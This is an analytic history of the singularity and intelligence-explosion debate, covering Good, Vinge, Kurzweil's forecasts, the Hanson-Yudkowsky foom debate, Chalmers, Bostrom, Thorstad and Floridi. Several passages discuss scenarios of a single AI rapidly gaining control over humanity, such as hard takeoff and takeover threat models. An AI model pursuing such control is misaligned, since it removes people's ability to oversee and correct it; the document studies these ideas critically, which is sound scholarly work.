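The blogger jefftk (2026) reports in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* having only ever seen people cite Good's paper for this one passage. The paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." jefftk thinks Good was worried that people would otherwise kill themselves off. Good therefore wanted the explosion to come early, whereas many people who accept his argument today want to delay it.

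Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. He was much closer on the hardware, expecting the first such machine to use "vast artificial neural circuitry" and to do an enormous number of things in parallel. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks running on highly parallel chips.

### Vinge's event horizon

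The word "singularity" came from another conversation, between the mathematician John von Neumann and his friend Stanislaw Ulam. Ulam recalled it in a tribute published in 1958, the year after von Neumann died. They had discussed how the ever faster progress of technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as people know them, but Ulam did not mention intelligent machines in the remark.

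Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, combined the word "singularity" with Good's idea. He first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, and wrote about it in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. In a passage reprinted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction under *Singularity*, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach a turning point that nobody could see past, which he compared to the inside of a black hole. Vinge added that the problem already troubled science-fiction writers. To keep a world more than a century ahead intelligible, they had to imagine a nuclear war in between that held back progress.

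In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) gave a fuller reason for thinking the future unpredictable. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works. People can solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can imagine the results of different actions. He argued that minds able to do this at much higher speeds would be as far beyond people as people are beyond animals, and would produce developments that nobody now could foresee.

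This supports a weaker conclusion than the one Vinge drew. A beginner playing a chess champion cannot predict the champion's moves but can predict who will win. Vinge himself went on to predict a good deal about the minds that would follow the singularity, including that they would copy and merge parts of themselves.

He saw four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- Computers become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
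- A large computer network, together with its users, wakes up in the same way.
- People become so closely connected to computers that the users count as superhuman.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human brain.

Vinge thought that improving people was very likely much easier than building an AI from nothing, because the hardest problems were already solved in people. So far he has been wrong, since AI has advanced much faster than any means of making people more intelligent.

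Vinge gave dates because the journalist Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been promising success within thirty years for the past thirty years. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He still thought this range reasonable in comments written in 2003 and reprinted in Vinge (2013), *Technological Singularity*. As of December 2026, four years of it remain. Nobody has yet built the kind of mind Vinge predicted, one greater than human minds in general, although AI systems now prove theorems that the best mathematicians had failed to prove.

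Vinge based his dates largely on the steady improvement of hardware, and he openly discussed how they could be wrong. If single neurons were much more powerful than most people believed, the computers of 1993 might be ten billion times too weak to match a brain. By 2003 he was more worried about software. He proposed a half-joking law that the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power, so even exponential growth in computing would bring only steady gains. This is still one of the better reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion.

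In the same comments Vinge distinguished a *hard takeoff*, in which superhuman machines gain control within a few hundred hours, from a *soft takeoff*, which takes decades or perhaps more than a century. He thought foresight could make much more difference in a soft takeoff. But he did not think governments could prevent the singularity if it was possible at all, because every advance in automation brings such an advantage that a ban would only let somebody else achieve it first.

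Vinge also rejected Good's hope that the machine would be docile. He wrote that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. Yet in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) suggested that humanity's chances of surviving the century might be worse without a singularity, since the threat of war would remain.

### Kurzweil's dates

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil based his forecast on what he called the law of accelerating returns, which holds that each generation of technology provides better tools for making the next, so progress is exponential. His main evidence was the number of calculations per second that $1,000 would buy. That number had grown exponentially for about a hundred years, through electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. When each technology levelled off, another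 took over.

He got from this trend to his two famous dates in roughly the following way:

1. A human brain does about 10¹⁶ calculations per second.
2. A supercomputer would match this by 2010, and a $1,000 computer by around 2020.
3. Fast hardware is not enough, but brain scanning was improving exponentially too, and would help to produce good models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s.
4. The hardware and the models together would let a computer pass the Turing test by 2029.
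5. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, as many as ten billion human brains perform.
6. The world would by then be spending about a trillion dollars a year on computing, which is a billion times $1,000. The machines built in 2045 would therefore have a billion times the power of all human brains together, and Kurzweil set the singularity in that year.

The calculation extends a price trend to a fairly arbitrary threshold and never uses Good's loop. Going from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁶ in 25 years takes about 33 doublings, or one every nine months. If Kurzweil had set the threshold at a thousand times the power of all human brains instead of a billion times, he would have needed 20 fewer doublings, and the same average pace would have given a date of about 2030.

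| Kurzweil's forecast in 2005 | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A supercomputer reaches 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2010 | Japan's K computer did so in 2011 |
| $1,000 buys the same power around 2020 | A leading $1,499 graphics card of 2020 was a few hundred times too slow at standard precision |
| Brain scanning leads to an effective model of human intelligence by the mid-2020s | It did not |
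| A computer passes the Turing test by 2029 | GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute version in 2025 |
| The singularity comes in 2045 | Too early to judge |

In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Their rules are harder than a five-minute test, because each judge interviews each contestant for two hours. The date seemed eccentric to most people in 2005 but no longer does. Kurzweil may turn out to be right about 2029, though for reasons that have little to do with his argument. The machines that can hold a two-hour conversation learned from enormous amounts of text, not from scans of the brain, and they arrived even though cheap hardware had fallen well behind his schedule.

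Ratings of Kurzweil's smaller predictions depend heavily on who does the rating. In 2010 he reviewed 147 predictions he had made in 1999 for the year 2009, and judged 86% of them correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, later asked volunteers to assess the 2009 predictions, and they rated only a little over 40% as true or weakly true. When Armstrong repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, the figure was about a quarter. These results make Kurzweil's own ratings hard to take seriously, though 40% is not a bad score for detailed predictions made ten years ahead.

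### Critics of the curves

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis objected that "nothing in nature follows a pure exponential" and thought an S-shaped curve fitted real growth better. Kurzweil expected progress to shoot upwards after what he called the knee of the curve. Modis replied that if the curve is S-shaped, a quantity that has reached the knee will grow only about a hundredfold more before it stops.

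Kurzweil answered that he already accepted S-curves. Each computing technology follows one, and a new technology starts as the old one flattens. This is a reasonable description of the past hundred years, but it does not guarantee that a sixth technology will arrive on time. Kurzweil thought carbon nanotubes were the most likely successor to the integrated circuit, but in 2026 the industry still uses integrated circuits.

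Kurzweil also charted great events in the history of life and technology, showing shorter and shorter gaps between them. But people know more about recent events and divide them more finely, so a list of milestones will tend to cluster near the present whether or not progress has accelerated.

In 2005 Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at an American naval research centre, plotted a different measure and got the opposite result. He took a published list of important innovations, divided the number in each period by the world's population, and found that the rate per person had peaked in 1873. He projected that by 2024 it would fall to the level of the Dark Ages, which now looks badly wrong. An invention has to be made only once, however many people use it, so progress can speed up overall even while the rate per person falls. Huebner also relied on somebody's list of important innovations, as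 Kurzweil did, and their disagreement mostly shows how much a long historical curve depends on the choices of the person who draws it.

In *Singularity draft review*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2005) thought only Kurzweil's appeal to Moore's law was worth taking seriously. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every eighteen months to two years. Quiggin accepted that computing was improving very quickly, but observed that little else was. He noted that Kurzweil's book had taken six weeks to reach him from America, about as long as it would have taken to reach his great-grandfather by steamship. A reader replied that publishing contracts caused the delay, since nothing technical stopped Quiggin from downloading the book. This is a fair point about books, but it does not apply to physical goods such as cars, which cannot be downloaded.

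Quiggin then asked how a thousandfold fall in the cost of computing would affect the economy. The answer depends on the *elasticity of demand* for computing, which measures how much more people buy when the price falls. A thousandfold fall is about ten halvings. If the elasticity is 1.5, each halving raises total spending on computing by 41%, and ten halvings raise it 32-fold. Computing then takes up more and more of the economy, which begins to grow as fast as computing does. If the elasticity is 0.5, ten halvings reduce spending to a thirty-second of what it was. Computing becomes almost free, and the rest of the economy carries on as before.

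Ordinary growth of around 3% a year continues only if the elasticity stays very close to 1, which Quiggin called a "knife-edge". He suggested that it might, because many problems may be like weather forecasting, where each equal improvement takes many times more computing than the last. This is close to a law Vinge had proposed half in jest two years earlier. Quiggin was unconvinced that the singularity was near, but he would not rule out extremely fast growth and thought even a small probability of it was worth planning for.

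In October 2026 Quiggin (2026) republished the review as *The Singularity has been postponed*, with a subtitle comparing superhuman AI to fusion power, always twenty years away. His position in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026), published on 29 November, is less confident than that title. He thinks AI may take over the economy if superintelligent agents become a reality. Otherwise it may transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, leave others largely unchanged, and lose investors most of the money they have put into data centres. He finds the second outcome a bit more plausible, but adds that nobody can tell for sure.

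Quiggin's analysis is better than most criticism from 2005 because it identifies a quantity that economists can try to measure. But it concerns how much people will spend on AI rather than how well AI will be able to design AI, which is the subject of Good's argument. The two fields Quiggin expects AI to transform are also the ones AI research uses most.

### From a forecast to a movement

In 1991 Mark Potts, who called himself Mark Plus, coined the word "singularitarian" for someone who believes in the concept of a singularity. He belonged to the Extropians, a group of technological optimists who hoped to overcome ageing and other human limits. The word soon acquired the more active meaning of someone who tries to bring the singularity about.

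Eliezer Yudkowsky turned this into a creed in *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000). He defined a singularitarian as someone who believes that the singularity is possible, that it is a secular, non-mystical event, that it would benefit the world, and that people should work towards it. Critics have nonetheless called the movement a religion. Also in 2000, Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, at first hoping to bring about the singularity sooner.

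Within about eight months he had begun to doubt that a highly intelligent machine would automatically be benevolent. He turned from building powerful AI to making it friendly, much the same problem Good had covered with the word "docile". Singularitarians have disagreed ever since about whether to hasten or delay the singularity. Kurzweil's 2005 definition of a Singularitarian was milder, requiring only that a person understand the singularity and have thought about what it means for their own life.

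The Singularity Institute did not share Kurzweil's confidence in dates. It later wrote that it did not know when an intelligence explosion would occur, and that it suspected AI was mainly a software problem that faster chips would not solve. Kurzweil and the institute both turned out to be partly right. On Genewein and colleagues' figures for recent growth, better hardware and higher spending together contribute a little more than better algorithms do.

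By 2007 people were using "singularity" for several different claims, and Yudkowsky (2007) sorted them into three schools. LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky later founded, lists a leading figure for each.

| School | Leading figure | Main claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Kurzweil | Technology feeds on itself and follows smooth curves, so people can predict when things will happen | A long slowdown in the trends |
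| Event horizon | Vinge | Nobody can predict what happens once minds greater than human ones exist | Forecasts of that period that come true |
| Intelligence explosion | Good | Smarter minds design still smarter ones, and the process feeds on itself | AI that is excellent at AI research but brings smaller and smaller gains |

The strong versions of these claims conflict. Someone who uses Moore's law to describe the world of 2099 is predicting what the event-horizon school considers unpredictable. They also assume that chips will keep improving at a pace set by human engineers long after machines have taken over the engineering, an assumption nobody in Good's school should accept.

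An objection to one school may also not apply to the others. Modis and Huebner criticized smooth historical curves, and even if they were entirely right, their criticism would not affect Good's argument, which uses no historical curve. Similarly, a hundred years of cheaper computing is no evidence that a machine could improve its own design, because human engineers did nearly all the work of making computing cheaper.

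## The intelligence explosion as a philosophical argument, 2008 to 2024

Academics largely ignored Good's idea of an intelligence explosion for more than forty years. In November 2008 Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, began a long argument about it on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts and some later exchanges in more than 700 pages. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a sudden leap in the ability of a single AI.

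### One machine or many

Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and would have almost unprecedented effects. They disagreed about how likely a single AI was to go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. Hanson put the chance below 1% and Yudkowsky above 10%.

Yudkowsky argued, roughly, that an AI could improve itself through ordinary programming work. If it was asked to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories, and it used the old algorithm itself, it could install the new one and bring a better memory to its next job. Writing and science, by contrast, had given people more knowledge and better methods without changing the design of their brains. Yudkowsky expected the AI's leap in ability to take weeks or hours. He compared it to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron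 leads to an average of 0.9994 more and keeps growing if each leads to 1.0006.

Hanson replied with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to make a set of tools that improve one another and keep them private until it can dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor. The closest real case he knew was the work of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that good tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He thought minds were like cities in having so many interdependent parts that nobody could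 make one vastly better through a single brilliant theory.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart had improved only a small part of the work. If a tool makes people 50% better at a task that accounts for 5% of their performance, they gain 2.5% overall, which may be too little to lead to the next improvement. If the task accounts for half, they gain 25%. Most of the work of invention happens in the brain, which Engelbart could not redesign.

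Hanson also argued from history that the world's growth rate had seen only three sudden, lasting increases, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. The gains had spread more widely each time, and Britain, where the Industrial Revolution began, did not pull far ahead of the rest of western Europe. He therefore expected many AI systems to grow together by accumulating knowledge and sharing improvements. Hanson admitted that three cases were weak evidence. Yudkowsky thought they were a poor guide to AI, because "the future contains a feedback loop that the past does not".

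Some fifteen years later, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* checked their incidental predictions against events and found Hanson's somewhat more accurate. Yudkowsky was right that AI would make progress before anyone could emulate a human brain on a computer, and right to dismiss Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, which Hanson had thought promising. But Hanson was right that AI designs would converge, so that an improvement to one system would help many others. He was also more accurate about hardware. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind roughly as intelligent as a human's, but AI progress since 2012 has depended on enormous increases in computing power.

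This record is strong evidence against the idea that a machine in somebody's basement could take over the world in a weekend, but weaker evidence against a fast intelligence explosion inside a large company that already owns the hardware. Hanson listed information leaks among the things that keep competitors close together, and a company that stops publishing its methods leaks less information.

### Chalmers's three premises

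Chalmers presented his version of the argument in talks before he published it. After one of them the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained on his blog, Rationally Speaking (2009), that Chalmers would not define his main terms, "AI", "AI+" and "AI++". The 2010 paper defines all three:

1. There will be AI, meaning a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
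3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++, or superintelligence.
4. Therefore, there will be superintelligence before too long.

Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon" to mean within decades. His conclusion is therefore much milder than Yudkowsky's, and someone could accept all of it and still think a leap within weeks is absurd.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to emulate it, and the emulation would behave intelligently. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that evolution may have needed extraordinary luck, since any observers would find themselves on a planet where it had succeeded. Replying to his critics in 2012, Chalmers agreed that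 the argument from evolution should play only a secondary role.

The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method *extendible* if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but getting better at it does not produce geniuses. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. But machine learning is extendible, since people can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Developers have relied on machine learning, so this premise looks stronger now than it did in 2010.

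The third premise is Good's loop. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, then after 49 rounds the latest one is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original designer. The loop depends on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. His argument needs the thesis to hold only for enough rounds to reach superintelligence.

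A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences, at Berkeley, showed how much depends on this thesis with a parody of Good's argument. A superteacher would be better than any existing teacher at all kinds of teaching, including training teachers. It could therefore train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably be a 'teaching explosion'", which nobody expects. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the human brain limits what any pupil can learn. A defender of Good has to explain why designing AI is different. The most plausible answer is that an AI designer can change the learner, whereas a teacher has to work with the brain the pupil already has.

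All three premises include the qualification "absent defeaters". A *defeater* is something that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to build other intelligent systems. Defeaters include war, disaster, a shortage of resources, and a decision not to build the next machine or to prevent others from building it. Chalmers thinks a lack of will is the most likely defeater. When he asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the American government might prevent AI, they agreed that it would not, because a foreign power might then build it first.

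Some of these exceptions are quite broad. If a shortage of chips or electricity stopped progress, Chalmers could count it as a defeater, and his argument would still hold. But anyone who wants to know whether an explosion will happen has to account for these shortages.

### Bostrom's formula

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, tried to say how fast the process would go. *Optimization power* is the amount of design effort that goes into improving a system, adjusted for its quality. *Recalcitrance* is the amount of effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. Bostrom's formula is:

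Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Suppose an AI starts with an intelligence of 100 and does all the work of improving itself, so that its optimization power equals its intelligence. Recalcitrance starts at 2, so in the first year the AI gains 100 ÷ 2 = 50 units. The table shows what happens next if recalcitrance stays at 2, rises in proportion to intelligence, or falls in proportion.

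| Year | Recalcitrance constant | Recalcitrance rises | Recalcitrance falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 2 | 225 | 200 | 263 |
| 3 | 338 | 250 | 607 |
| 4 | 506 | 300 | 2,449 |
| 5 | 759 | 350 | 32,449 |

With constant recalcitrance, intelligence grows exponentially, by 50% a year. If recalcitrance rises, the AI gets cleverer every year but its work gets harder at the same rate, so it gains only 50 units each time. If recalcitrance falls, intelligence explodes. All three cases are identical for the first year, so one successful round of self-improvement would not be enough to tell which applied.

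Bostrom's model assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. Thorstad reports that intelligence in this model doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Bostrom thought the real process was highly likely to take no more than a few years, and perhaps only days or hours.

Bostrom gave several reasons for expecting low recalcitrance. Engineers could quickly simplify and speed up the first emulated brain. An AI could read everything in the Library of Congress, or run on more hardware. Somebody might find the one missing software insight, or an AI's general reasoning might become good enough for it to improve itself. Thorstad accepts that the first three improvements are plausible, but says nothing shows they would be large and lasting enough for an explosion. He thinks the last two merely restate the hope that an explosion will happen. He also notes that humanity already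 has the Library of Congress, and it "has only taken us so far". Training on enormous amounts of text has since improved AI far more than this remark suggests, though it took years and a great deal of hardware.

### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

When Chalmers replied to 26 commentaries on his paper, he was mildly disappointed that none had focused on the proportionality thesis. Thorstad did so in 2024. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a sensible idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He objects only to the singularity hypothesis's assumptions about growth, and he thinks its falsity "should be uncontroversial".

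His statement of the hypothesis requires growth to keep accelerating through many orders of magnitude, until machines control humanity's future. World population grew exponentially or even faster for much of the twentieth century, and a famous 1960 model projected that it would become infinite in 2026, but growth slowed and the population is now a little over eight billion.

Thorstad's first reason for doubt is that a claim with a low initial probability needs strong evidence. This is true, but people disagree about the initial probability of an intelligence explosion. Thorstad compares the hypothesis with ordinary technologies, whose growth usually levels off. Hanson's history of three sudden accelerations makes another one seem less strange, although it doesn't support a leap by a single machine.

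He also argues that good ideas become harder to find because researchers make the easy discoveries first. American regulators approved over forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 2014, research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive. Replacing human researchers with machines would not solve this problem, since the difficulty lies in the subject rather than the people studying it.

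Computer chips can also support the argument for an intelligence explosion. Chips improved exponentially throughout those 43 years because companies kept increasing their research effort. If AI does the research, each improvement in AI adds to that effort automatically. Whether that is enough depends on whether the effort grows faster than the difficulty of the research.

Yudkowsky argued instead that the search for better brains had met no diminishing returns, at least up to the human level. He pointed out that natural selection took no longer over the later stages of human brain evolution than over the earlier ones, and that the human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of the same size. But his argument assumes that natural selection worked with roughly constant efficiency, which Hanson doubted, and it is no evidence about what happens above the human level.

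Thorstad's third reason is bottlenecks. If a process has ten steps that take equally long, and engineers make nine of them instantaneous, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. In AI research, the slow steps include the physical ones that Good left out, such as building factories. Engineers can sometimes avoid a slow step by choosing a different design, so bottlenecks aren't always permanent. The argument is still convincing against an explosion that takes days, but less convincing against the decades-long one that Chalmers considers. Research ten times faster than today's would also still be a very large change.

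Thorstad's fourth reason is that growth runs into physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and chips overheat if engineers put too much power through them. Chalmers agrees that there are limits, but sees no reason to think that humans are near them. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, far less than a data centre, so much more efficient thinking machines are evidently physically possible, though people may not find a quick way to build them.

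The fifth reason is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, which found that exponential growth in computing power had produced only linear gains in performance in every case. He adds that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but nobody would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

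The evidence from chess and Go is weaker than it sounds, because their rating scale is logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score ten times as much as the opponent, and one rated 800 points above should score a hundred times as much. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Chalmers pointed out in 2010 that if the argument for an explosion works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some other scale, perhaps a logarithmic one. Thorstad could fairly reply that defenders of the hypothesis should then say which scale they mean and why it is the right one.

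He also criticises the evidence that Chalmers and Bostrom offer. Chalmers had written that a fairly small difference in design ability, such as that between Turing and an average person, leads to a large difference in what they design, "a computer and nothing of importance". Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when many easy discoveries remained. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, because some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer. Both criticisms are right, and they leave the proportionality thesis with very little direct support in Chalmers's paper.

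Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom is only partly successful. Bostrom assumed that Moore's law and better software were doubling the capacity of AI systems every 18 months with roughly constant effort, and inferred that recalcitrance was falling. Thorstad objects that the effort needed to double hardware capacity had risen eighteenfold. But recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one more *unit* of capacity, not to double it. If capacity doubles every two years for 43 years, it grows about three million-fold, so a doubling at the end adds about three million times as many units as one at the start. Since the later doubling takes only eighteen times the effort, the recalcitrance of hardware fell enormously, much as Bostrom said. Thorstad's objection therefore depends almost entirely on his other point, that better hardware does not bring a proportional gain in intelligence.

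Thorstad thinks his criticism also weakens the best-known argument that AI might destroy humanity. If AI improves slowly, people and other machines have time to respond before any one system takes control. Some writers have begun to argue for the danger without assuming an intelligence explosion. Thorstad approves, but says they still have to show that less powerful machines could do so much damage.

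### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Chalmers, Bostrom and Thorstad all write as if one machine could be twice as intelligent as another. Müller objects that Kurzweil and Bostrom, neither of whom discusses intelligence at length, seem to treat it as "a one-dimensional property", so that all intelligent beings could be ranked from least to most intelligent. If intelligence instead consists of many separate abilities, a machine might improve greatly at some and not at others, and "far more intelligent than humans" would have no clear meaning.

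Chalmers had already answered this objection by restating his argument without the word "intelligence". The restated argument requires only one ability that helps a system build successors with more of the same ability. Programming might be one, because a better programmer can write a program that is better still at programming. Other abilities will then improve only if they depend on programming, or if a better programmer can build systems that have them. He thought scientific ability was more likely to improve this way than happiness. The restated argument avoids Müller's objection but supports a narrower prediction, because an explosion in programming ability might do little for a machine's political judgement or its skill at running a hospital.

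In a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that intelligence depends on its surroundings. A human brain would be of little use in the body of an octopus, and a child who grew up without human company would not become a scientist. Most people with extremely high IQs achieve nothing extraordinary. Chollet thought that inventions come from civilisation as a whole rather than from any single brain, so making one brain cleverer would not set off an intelligence explosion.

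Earlier critics told Chalmers that AI would lack a body and a culture, and he replied that engineers could supply both. Language models already have much of human culture because they were trained on what people have written. Yudkowsky's remark that chimpanzees cannot work as scientists in human society also counts against Chollet, since it suggests that the right surroundings are not enough without the right brain. Hanson thought that people differed from chimpanzees mainly in their ability to accumulate knowledge through culture. If he and Chollet are right, one isolated machine is unlikely to leap far ahead, but a large population of AI systems sharing discoveries might still improve very quickly.

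The computer scientist Toby Walsh made several objections in 2016, most of which overlap with Thorstad's. One that does not overlap is that thinking faster is different from thinking better, because a dog that thought a thousand times faster would still not play chess. Chalmers had written that even if intelligence met diminishing returns, much faster machines could have some of the same effects as an explosion, and he imagined a being that did the work of the Manhattan Project in one second. Walsh's example does little to weaken this argument, because Chalmers is speeding up minds that are already as good as the best scientists. They would quickly solve any problem that such scientists could eventually solve, though not necessarily any others.

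### Testing the proportionality thesis

Chalmers wrote in 2012 that the prospects for a full singularity might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and most of Thorstad's reasons for doubt are reasons to think the thesis will fail at some point. How long it has to hold depends on how much each generation improves on the last. At 10% per generation, a hundredfold improvement takes 49 generations, and it would be surprising if the thesis held through so many. If each generation is twice as good as the last, it takes only seven.

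Researchers could test the thesis by keeping the number of human staff and the amount of computing power fixed, and measuring how much each generation of AI contributes to the next. The thesis would become much more credible if better AI researchers kept producing equal or larger proportional gains over several generations. Thorstad's position would become much more credible if each new system was clearly better at research but improved its successor by less. In practice AI companies also increase their spending and hire more people, so faster progress alone would not show that the AI caused it.

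## Floridi's case against both camps and its forerunners, 1967 to 2025

Luciano Floridi is probably the best known of the writers who care less about how intelligent machines will become than about how living with machines affects people. He thinks singularitarians and their opponents have been quarrelling pointlessly while mindless machines changed how people act and understand themselves. Much of this argument predates his books.

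### Forerunners

In 1967 the MIT historian Bruce Mazlish published the essay *The Fourth Discontinuity*. He started from Sigmund Freud's remark that science had wounded human vanity three times. Copernicus had moved the earth from the centre of the universe, Darwin had put people among the animals, and Freud himself had argued that the conscious mind is not in charge. Mazlish thought people still imagined one last gap, between themselves and machines. He argued that people had evolved together with their tools and that the same scientific concepts explain how brains and computers work. He blamed much of the distrust of technology on a refusal to accept this continuity with machines.

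Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, was alarmed by how readily people attributed understanding to a program. In the mid-1960s he wrote ELIZA, whose most famous script imitated a psychotherapist. It searched each sentence the user typed for keywords and rearranged the sentence into a reply, so that "I am unhappy" might produce "How long have you been unhappy?" If it found no keyword, it printed a stock phrase such as "Please go on". Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Some psychiatrists hoped that computers would soon treat several hundred patients an hour.

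In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum asked what computers *ought* not to do, even if they could. McCarthy had thought that judges know nothing that people couldn't tell a computer. Weizenbaum replied that a computer should not be a judge or a psychotherapist even if it reached the right decisions, because people in those positions owe others a respect and understanding that come from having lived a human life. This argument doesn't depend on machines performing badly, so later progress in AI does not weaken it.

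Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, spent six years observing and interviewing people who used computers, many of them children, for *The Second Self* (1984). When one seven-year-old boy kept losing at noughts and crosses to Merlin, a hand-held electronic game, he threw it into the sand and called it a cheat. Other children told him that Merlin could not cheat, because cheating requires knowing that one is cheating. Earlier psychologists had found that children decide whether a thing is alive by asking whether it moves by itself. The children Turkle studied argued instead about what the toy knew and felt. They also tended to say that people are special because they have feelings, whereas philosophers had traditionally pointed to reason. The toy had affected the children's idea of a person, though they did not agree about whether it had a mind.

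The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, building on the work of the American philosopher Don Ihde, gave a general account of such effects, arguing that technology *mediates* action by changing what people notice and which choices they face. One of his main examples in *Moralizing Technology* (2011) is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy. The scan shows the fetus apart from the mother's body and lets doctors measure it against a norm, so people begin to see it as a patient. If the scan suggests a disorder, the parents have to decide whether to continue the pregnancy. Even refusing the scan is now a decision. The scanner has changed what it means to expect a child, though nobody thinks it understands anything.

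### The two churches

Floridi published his argument in a philosophers' newsletter in 2015 and expanded it in 2022. According to Floridi, in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*, the debate about AI has become a dispute between two churches. Singularitarians believe in three dogmas:

1. Some form of artificial superintelligence is likely to appear in the foreseeable future.
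2. Humanity runs a major risk of coming under its domination.
3. People alive today have a primary responsibility to prevent it or to make sure that it is benign.

These describe Bostrom and the later Yudkowsky fairly well, but not Kurzweil, who mostly looks forward to the singularity. By 2022 Floridi had loosened the first dogma to say that superintelligence is "likely or at least not impossible". Almost everybody accepts that looser claim, including Floridi, who says in the same article that true AI is logically possible.

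He also accuses singularitarians of choosing dates near enough to cause worry but too far off for anyone to hold them to account. He wishes they were more like Robert Metcalfe, an inventor of Ethernet, who promised to eat his words if the internet did not collapse in 1996. Metcalfe kept the promise in 1997 by putting the article in a food processor and drinking it. The accusation is unfair to Kurzweil, who had bet publicly in 2002 on a date within his own likely lifetime.

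Floridi's main argument is that superintelligence is logically possible but implausible. Something is logically possible if it involves no contradiction. An unknown relative could have died this morning and left a person ten million dollars, but it would be foolish to start spending the money. Floridi compares superintelligence to Bertrand Russell's hypothetical china teapot, which orbits the sun and is too small for any telescope to find. He grants that a superintelligence would bring deep trouble if it appeared, but adds that the same is true of the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse. When a colleague told him that flying had also seemed impossible, he answered that the same reasoning would show that people may become immortal.

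This is a good reply to anyone who offers only a bare possibility. But Chalmers had offered more in 2010, including an argument from evolution and an account of which methods of building AI people could extend, and Floridi discusses neither. Floridi calls true AI "utterly implausible" on the grounds that nobody knows how to begin engineering it, partly because people understand so little about their own brains. This reason now looks weak, because developers have since trained language models without fully understanding what goes on inside them, much as Turing expected. Floridi can still deny that a language model is true AI, but then his argument does not show what language models will be unable to do.

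*Unknown Future, Repeated Present* (Simeone, 2022) compares Floridi, who gives no probabilities, with Bostrom, who wrote that refusing to give them only hides the uncertainty. People might call a chance of one in a hundred or one in a billion "implausible", but the first would justify a great deal of precaution and the second almost none.

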